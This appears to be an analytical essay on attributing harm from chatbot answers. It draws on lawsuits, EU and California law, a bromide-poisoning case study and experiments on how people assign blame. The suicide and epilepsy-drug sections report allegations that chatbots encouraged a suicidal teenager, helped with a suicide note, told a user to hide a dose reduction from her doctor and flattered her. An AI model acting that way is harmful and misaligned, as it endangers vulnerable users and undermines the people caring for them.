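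| State | Rule | She receives if 40% at fault | She receives if 55% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Reduce the award by her share | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| Florida | The same, but nothing if her share is above 50% | $6,000 | $0 |
| Maryland | Nothing if she was at fault at all | $0 | $0 |

### Whether the reader should have checked

The clearest ruling on a customer's duty to check is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, and the airline later refused the refund.

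Air Canada argued that the correct information was available on its website. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, reasoning that it was just part of the website.

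Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement on which the claimant reasonably relied. (The two fares in his decision add up to $1,640.36, but he used $1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost $10 to an error in arithmetic.)

Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada offered little evidence. The pharmacy also has a better argument than the airline did, because Moffatt had two conflicting statements from the same company, whereas Marta had the manufacturer's leaflet, which most people would consider more authoritative than a chatbot. Marta could reply that she had uploaded the leaflet and reasonably expected the chatbot to have read it.

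In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court considered radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI over a ChatGPT answer that its reader had good reason to doubt. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. After several failed attempts, it falsely answered that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

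Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The court held that a reasonable reader in the position of Riehl, the ChatGPT user, could not have understood the answer that way. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up and had seen its disclaimers, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's data. He knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

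The law professor Eric Goldman warns in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers alone could defeat such claims, bringing more of them would be pointless. But the court relied on more than disclaimers, and its reasoning applies much better to Riehl than to a first-time user who sees the same notice under every answer.

The two decisions are compatible because Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer, while Riehl had several reasons to doubt the one he received. When attributing harm in either case, it helps to ask what the particular reader knew when reading the answer.

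Courts expect much more of lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over the brief with six invented citations. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using AI, but held that lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He fined them largely because they stood by the citations after others had questioned them. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines weren't enough of a deterrent and removed three lawyers from the case.

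The sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca* concerned the lawyers' professional duties. OpenAI wasn't a party to the case, so the judge didn't have to decide whether ChatGPT's false assurance also made the company responsible.

### When a user dies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court order from Florida, treats a user's interpretation as a possible result of bad design. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, became attached to fictional characters he talked to on the app Character.AI, and died by suicide in February 2024. In his last messages he asked a character what it would say if he could come home to it right now, and it encouraged him to do so. Taken literally, the reply contains no false claim and doesn't mention suicide, but its meaning depends on what he meant by "home".

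Megan Garcia alleged that the human-like design of an app's AI characters was a defect and had led her son to read too much into their words. The app's makers argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims and that the app wasn't a product. Google, which she also sued, argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also accepted that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer if the allegations were true. The same reasoning could apply to the company whose model runs inside the pharmacy's chatbot.

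At this stage, though, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death. According to the order, his therapist, who didn't know about the app, had blamed social media for his problems.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that GPT-4o's human-like manner and sycophancy led to his suicide in April 2025. They allege that the model gave him instructions, helped with his suicide note and advised him not to tell them about an earlier attempt (Fortune, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If true, this would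 help show that a safer design was available.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and argued that his misuse and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Its terms forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI also argued that he had had suicidal thoughts for years beforehand and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

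A company that offers a free chatbot to the public can expect teenagers to use it and people in despair to confide in it, so a use can be foreseeable even if it breaks the terms of use. The argument about his earlier suicidal thoughts is stronger, because it directly concerns whether he would have died anyway. But someone who is already suicidal can still die because of a chatbot's responses. The referrals to help matter less if ChatGPT also gave the assistance his parents describe, so the order and content of the messages are more informative than the number of referrals.

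EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed against OpenAI on 27 October 2026 by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy. Wan took 400 milligrams of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine a day and worried that it was affecting her speech before job interviews. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan on 16 January to reduce the dose to zero over about 25 days, advised her not to tell her doctor at an appointment on 29 January, and praised her for declining a blood test. She died on or about 12 February of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

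The parents allege that stopping the drug contributed to her death. OpenAI's spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said the version she had used was no longer available. His reported comments don't address what caused her death, and retiring that version afterwards has no bearing on it.

The 25-day plan was longer than the two-week minimum on the drug's US label, although the parents also allege that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions. The more serious allegations concern what else ChatGPT told Wan, so checking only the plan's length would miss most of the alleged problem. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that Wan had seizures as the dose fell, and that ChatGPT allegedly described her symptoms as part of recovery. Wan herself wanted to reduce the dose, so the advice to hide the reduction from her doctor may matter most, because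 the doctor could have intervened.

According to The New York Times, as cited by WPXI, the chat logs contain at least 158 questions from Wan about her concerns with reducing the drug. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors, but usually did not. OpenAI could cite the questions as evidence that she understood the danger, while her parents could argue that each one was an opportunity for the chatbot to change its advice.

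The medical evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre after death, well below the laboratory's range of 3 to 14, which supports the claim that she had sharply reduced the drug. About 1 in 1,000 adults with epilepsy die suddenly and unexpectedly each year. Over 27 days, the time between the start of the plan and her death, the risk is about 1 in 13,500, so the timing fits her parents' account. However, the risk varies widely between patients, and some die this way while taking their medicine as prescribed. Among enough users with epilepsy, a few such deaths would coincide with a change of dose by chance.

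Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the claimants, expected three more suits it filed in October to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. One concerns a 15-year-old who, the claimants allege, had no history of mental illness, so OpenAI couldn't easily repeat its argument from the Raine case about earlier suicidal thoughts. Neither the Raine case nor the Wan case appears to have reached a verdict yet.

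### When a user harms someone else

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in *Joshi v. OpenAI* (2026). She alleges that Ikner planned the attack using information from ChatGPT, including when the student union was busiest. According to CyberScoop, she also alleges that ChatGPT could recall his earlier conversations, and that hundreds of chats taken together should have revealed a plan.

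OpenAI replied that ChatGPT wasn't responsible and had given factual answers with publicly available information (The Star, *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court*, 2026). In September 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and no obligation to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi responded in October that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion yet.

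The two sides compare what happened with different alternatives. OpenAI's point about public information implies that Ikner could have found the same facts with a search engine, in which case the answers made little difference. Joshi's allegation about the pattern of chats compares OpenAI with a company that noticed the danger and alerted someone. That allegation doesn't depend on whether a search engine could have supplied the same facts, but Joshi would still have to show that OpenAI could have recognised the plan and that a warning would probably have stopped the attack.

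Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, and Kentucky has sued the maker of Character.AI, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. A federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court in September 2026, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Consumer-protection claims often concern how a company sold or described its product, so a state may be able to win them without proving what caused any one person's injury.

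### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries have to write into national law, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's.

Software counts as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, but information by itself does not. How courts will apply this distinction to a chatbot's answer is uncertain. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a newspaper didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader was injured.

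A chatbot company could argue that "every eight hours" is the same kind of mistake. Marta could reply that a newspaper only prints advice that someone has written, while the chatbot's software produces the answer itself. Her argument seems better, but the court has not decided the point yet.

Several of the directive's rules bear directly on the division between output and interpretation:

- **Foreseeable use:** Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use when judging whether a product is defective. According to the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as mistakes from lack of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. Warnings can't by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe.
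- **Disclosure of evidence:** A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. This could include the system prompt and tool logs that Marta can't obtain herself. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the company proves otherwise.
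- **The injured person's fault:** A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the person's own fault contributed to the damage. Someone else's contribution doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person.

Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court can presume the link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. It can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely.

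### Two California laws

Two relevant California laws took effect in January 2026. One of them, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument in Moffatt's case. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else, including the user, was at fault.

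SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which maintain a human-like relationship with their users. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, but they must connect the injury to the violation. The law exempts chatbots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't help Marta.

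### Why a legal outcome may not identify the cause

A case can end without any finding on what caused the harm. Garcia's case settled, and companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity. Walters lost partly because he conceded that he suffered no actual damages and offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done. His loss doesn't mean that the false accusation came from a source other than ChatGPT.

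When a civil court does decide on causation, the claimant usually has to show that the AI's answer more likely than not caused the harm. If the only evidence is how often groups of users came to harm, the probability of necessity (the chance that the harm would not have happened without the answer) must exceed 50%, which means the answer must have more than doubled the risk.

Suppose 12 in 1,000 users come to harm after a chatbot's answer, and 9 in 1,000 would after a better one. The probability of necessity is 25%, so all 12 would lose in court, even though a better answer would have prevented harm to about three of them. If the better answer reduced the number to 4, the probability would be 67% and all 12 could win, including about four who would have come to harm anyway.

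A court can also use a legal presumption to decide a case without learning what happened. Under the EU directive, a company that withholds its logs may lose because the court presumes a defect. Similarly, a finding that Marta was 40% at fault is a judgement about how careless she was compared with the pharmacy, not about how much of the accident she caused.

Litigation can nevertheless produce evidence that investigators couldn't otherwise get, such as internal documents and sworn testimony, and it gives each side a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's account. The findings of fact are often more useful for attribution than the result. For example, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare if given a correct answer, because Moffatt had looked into bereavement fares beforehand and diligently pursued the refund.

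## One case worked from the record to a written finding

In August 2025 a medical journal published the case of a man who had poisoned himself by eating sodium bromide in place of table salt after consulting ChatGPT. The medical evidence is strong but the conversation is missing, so the case shows how much an investigator can conclude without a transcript.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no history of physical or mental illness. He came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him, and at first he mentioned no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape. The hospital held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic. His chloride reading was very high, but bromide can register as chloride on the usual test.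 A dedicated test found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre of blood, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks.

As he improved, he told the doctors how it had begun. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it as salt for three months.

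### What the doctors knew about the conversation

Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the patient's chat. They inferred from the timing that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and wrote that they could never know for certain what it had answered. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, it included bromide in its answer and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know.

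The only evidence of the original answer is half a sentence. According to the doctors, the man learned from ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". It isn't clear whether he remembered the part about cleaning or the doctors guessed it. If he remembered it, he knew that the answer wasn't about food, and the idea of eating bromide was his own. If the doctors guessed it, it isn't evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. The doctors' notes from talking to him might show which happened, even without the chat.

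Later accounts filled the gap in different ways. Gulf News, in *60-year-old follows ChatGPT salt diet tips, ends up hospitalised for 3 weeks*, reported that the AI "recommended sodium bromide". According to Gizmodo, ChatGPT had apparently told him the swap was safe. Popular Science, in *Man develops psychosis following ChatGPT’s salt-free diet*, wrote that, according to the doctors, he may have misinterpreted the answer because of how he phrased his question. The case report contains none of these statements.

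Researchers did much the same. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) describes him as "following advice from the AI chatbot", and Pierre and colleagues write that he took bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. But Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* (2025) kept the uncertainty. An investigator who started from almost any of the other accounts would have had an answer to the main question before looking at the evidence.

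### The case in six stages

In this table, "established" means that the evidence doesn't depend on the man's memory.

| Stage | Established | Probable | Unknown | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What he told the model | Nothing | He asked what could replace chloride | Whether he mentioned food | His messages in the saved chat |
| How the model interpreted it | Nothing | Nothing | Whether it took this for a question about food or about chemistry | The whole chat, including earlier messages |
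| What the model answered | ChatGPT 3.5 named bromide when the doctors asked a similar question | It named bromide to him too | For what purpose, and with what warning | The answer, with its date and model version |
| What he understood | Nothing | Bromide can take the place of chloride | Whether he noticed a stated purpose or warning | Anything he wrote about it at the time |
| What he believed | Nothing | Chloride was bad for him and bromide was safe to eat | How far the answer convinced him | Browser history, messages to friends |
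| What he did | He took in a toxic amount of bromide | He used it as salt for three months | How much he ate, and whether the label warned him | The order, the packaging and any later chats |

Most of the "probable" column rests on the man's own account. The case report mentions no lawsuit or other reason for him to invent it. But he gave it while recovering from psychosis, at least three months after the decisions he was describing, and the doctors paraphrased it.

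The doctors wrote that they would never know the exact output, but the chat may still exist, because ChatGPT normally keeps conversations in the user's account until the user deletes them. The case report doesn't mention whether anyone asked the man to look for it.

The last stage has the best evidence. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide in food and feed*, a European food-safety review, describes infants who developed side effects from bromide medicine at 890 to 1,230 milligrams per litre of blood, and an adult who survived about 12,000. Tolerance varies, but the man's level of 1,700 is well within the range that has made people ill. He was also short of vitamin B12, which can itself cause psychosis, and the antipsychotic may have helped him recover. However, he was off the antipsychotic and still well two weeks after leaving hospital. Bromide is very probably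 the main cause of his psychosis, though perhaps not the only one.

ChatGPT probably didn't give him the idea of avoiding chloride, because in the doctors' account he had already decided on the experiment. That decision rested on a mistake, since the body needs chloride. If he told ChatGPT about his plan, a competent answer would have corrected the mistake before discussing substitutes.

He probably wouldn't have eaten bromide if the answer hadn't mentioned it. In his own reading he had found only advice about sodium, and ordinary salt substitutes are mostly potassium chloride, which would have defeated his purpose. *Bromide of Sodium* (1871), a short medical note, does report a New York doctor's view that sodium bromide tastes very like common salt and can replace it in food as a treatment for epilepsy. A determined reader could find this note, but most people wouldn't look there for diet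 advice.

Later chats could matter as much as the first one. Before he went to hospital, the man had noticed acne, tiredness, insomnia and great thirst. The first answer is the only one to judge unless he asked ChatGPT about these symptoms. If he did, and mentioned the bromide, ChatGPT had another chance to warn him.

### Three possible transcripts

Suppose that the saved chat turned up. The finding would depend on which of these it contained:

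| | ChatGPT recommended bromide for eating | ChatGPT named bromide for another purpose | ChatGPT warned him and he went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | False and dangerous | True, but incomplete if he had mentioned food | Sound, if the warning was specific |
| His understanding | Correct | A misreading, if he thought the answer covered food | Correct, unless he missed the warning |
| His reliance | He followed a wrong answer that he could have checked | He went beyond the answer | He acted against the answer |
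| The most useful action | OpenAI trains the model never to suggest toxic substances as food | The model asks what the substitute is for | He heeds the warning |

The middle transcript seems the most likely, because the doctors' own test produced something similar. It is also the hardest to judge, because the judgment depends on what the man asked. If he asked only what can replace chloride, a chemist might have given the same answer, and the model's main fault would be not asking why. If he wrote that he wanted to stop eating chloride, the lack of a warning in an answer about cleaning products would be a serious omission, even if every claim in the answer was true. The doctors' question, as they describe it, didn't mention food, so their test can't show how ChatGPT would have answered someone who did.

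A warning wouldn't remove ChatGPT from the list of causes. If the man first learned of bromide from ChatGPT's answer, he wouldn't have eaten it without that answer. The warning would change what OpenAI should have done differently, which may be nothing. But "context matters" wouldn't count as a warning, because a reader couldn't learn from it that bromide is poisonous.

In all three versions, the man could have looked up sodium bromide before he ate it. He planned to eat it every day for months, so a few minutes' reading was clearly worth the effort.

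### The written finding

Without the transcript, a finding might read as follows:

Sodium bromide poisoned the man and very probably caused his psychosis. He ate it in place of table salt, for three months by his account. He had probably decided to give up chloride before he consulted ChatGPT, which probably named bromide as a replacement. Without that answer, he probably would not have eaten it. Because the conversation is missing, it is unknown whether ChatGPT recommended bromide as food, named it for another purpose or warned against eating it. This finding therefore does not attribute an error to the model or a misreading to the man. He could have looked up sodium bromide before eating it. If ChatGPT gave no warning, OpenAI could have trained it to give one and to ask what the replacement was for. If the label had no warning, the seller could have added one. The saved chat, with its date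 and model version, could change this finding.

Readers attach different numbers to "probably", so the investigator should define it, for instance as 65% to 90%, with "very probably" for anything higher. These percentages express the investigator's confidence in each statement, not how blame is divided.

OpenAI might want the finding to mention its terms of use. When Live Science asked about the case in 2025, a spokesperson cited these terms, under which the service isn't for diagnosing or treating illness and users shouldn't rely on its output as their only source of truth. But the man wasn't trying to diagnose or treat an illness, and these general terms don't mention bromide.

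The finding doesn't split blame by percentage because causal shares needn't add up to 100%. Experimental evidence also suggests that people don't assign such percentages consistently. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in invented cases of harm involving AI. They answered yes-or-no questions about each party, such as whether it could have prevented the harm, and then divided the fault in percentages.

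When a participant's answers counted more heavily against one party than another, the participant assigned that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the shares were shuffled at random. But when the answers about two parties were identical, their shares were within ten points in only 37% of comparisons, not much better than the 27% from shuffling. Some of this spread may be reasonable, because yes-or-no answers don't record differences of degree. Even so, people seem much better at ranking parties by fault than at deciding how large each party's share should be.

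The investigator should also write down the facts before considering who would have to pay. In the last part of the experiment, some participants learned that a company with at least 51% of the fault could have to pay all of the victim's compensation. One of them then raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, justifying this with an assumption that wasn't in the story, that the company had led the user to think his data was safe. Only 10 of 258 judgements crossed a legal threshold after participants learned of it.

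### Common mistakes and how they show

| Mistake | How it shows in a finding |
|---|---|
| Judging by the outcome | "The answer put a man in hospital, so it was a bad answer." |
| Treating a benchmark rate as evidence about one answer | "A third of ChatGPT's health conversations are risky, so this one probably was." |
| Taking a rerun for the original | "The doctors asked the same question and got the same answer." |
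| Inferring the user's beliefs from the model's words | "ChatGPT called bromide a substitute, so he thought it was safe." |
| Stopping at the last person to act | "Nobody made him eat it." |

To check for the first mistake, the investigator can imagine that a friend threw the bromide away before the man ate any. ChatGPT's answer and the man's decision to trust it would have been no better or worse. If the investigator would judge either one differently in that case, the original judgment was based on the outcome.

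When the transcript is missing, benchmark rates can't establish how ChatGPT answered a particular question. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 100 health conversations from each of four countries in the Global South and rated 128 of the 400 as high-risk, 61 of them because of incorrect or harmful advice. Someone acting for the man could cite the 32% that were high-risk, and OpenAI could cite the 68% that weren't, but his question about chloride came a year or more earlier.

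Several writers have misread the rerun. In its later article *Diagnostic dilemma*, Live Science says the doctors checked what ChatGPT would do "if asked the same question", and that "once again, the bot suggested bromide salt". But nobody knows what the man asked. In *Don't Overtrust AI Medical Advice*, a Malaysian consumer group also says the doctors replicated his query. The group credits the case report to the wrong author and cites it second-hand, which suggests the writer hadn't read it. The doctors describe only one response, from a model that may not have been the one he used.

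Gizmodo's account infers what the man believed when it says he started taking bromide with an all-clear from the AI. Even a transcript containing the words "bromide is safe" wouldn't prove that those words convinced him. He had studied nutrition and might have trusted his own judgement, or the seller's website. A message to a friend saying "ChatGPT says it's fine" would be much better evidence.

The tendency to trace harm no further back than the last person to act has the most research behind it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people stories about thefts from bank accounts. In one, an AI instructs a person to hack the accounts and the person does it. On scales of 0 to 100, participants rated the person higher than the AI both as a cause (83 against 57) and for blame (87 against 57). Yet they estimated that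 the thefts would have been about as likely without the person as without the AI.

Participants rated the person as more of a cause even when the person gave the instruction and the AI carried it out, so acting last doesn't fully explain the result. In a chatbot case, the user is usually both the last to act and the only human, so both tendencies would lead people to see the user as more of a cause. However, hacking is a deliberate crime, and people may judge an honest mistake about salt more kindly.

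When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants rated the user as less of a cause, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. A finding that mentions only the man and ChatGPT may make him seem like more of a cause than one that also covers OpenAI and the seller.

Blaming the chatbot can have the same effect. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told these participants that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Often everyone's share had grown in proportion, but in 26 judgements the victim or user gained more than a proportional share. One participant first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35%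 and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the participant gave the victim 25%, the user 45% and the company only 30%.

The user and the victim were different people in those cases, but they are the same man in the bromide case, so both shifts would count against him. An investigator can guard against this by stating what OpenAI could have done, instead of attributing the fault to "ChatGPT".

One of the invented cases resembles the transcript with the warning. A man with a kidney condition gets a chatbot's diet plan through a friend. He ignores the chatbot's advice to consult a doctor, adds a weekly fast that the friend suggested, and damages his kidneys. When the AI was excluded, participants gave him 64% of the fault on average. But in that case the chatbot's plan was harmless and the fasting did the damage, whereas bromide would have been dangerous to anyone who ate enough of it.

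Describing the chatbot in human terms may affect how readers assign responsibility less than one would expect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people rank users, developers and AI systems by responsibility before and after reading several pages about AI. Human-like wording had little or no immediate effect compared with neutral wording. The texts were general articles, so the wording of a written finding about an accident might have a different effect. The evidence doesn't prove that "ChatGPT advised him to eat bromide", which is a better objection to that sentence than its human-like wording.

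Companies can also use the last human decision as a defence. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a lawsuit alleging that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care to elderly patients. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Even if they did, an investigator would need to know how often the reviewers departed from the algorithm and what happened to them when they did.

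Killoran and Park agree that an AI can't be morally responsible, but they argue that people's anger at it is useful information. "I don't know how it works" suggests that the system is too opaque, "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that it has taken too much control from people, and "it should never allow that to happen" suggests that it has broken a shared norm. Their paper is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether each complaint reliably points to the failure they pair it with. Someone who says that ChatGPT should never suggest eating bromide gives investigators good reason to ask how OpenAI tests answers about toxic substances. But the complaint isn't evidence that ChatGPT did suggest it, especially if the person learned of the case from an article that had filled in the missing answer.
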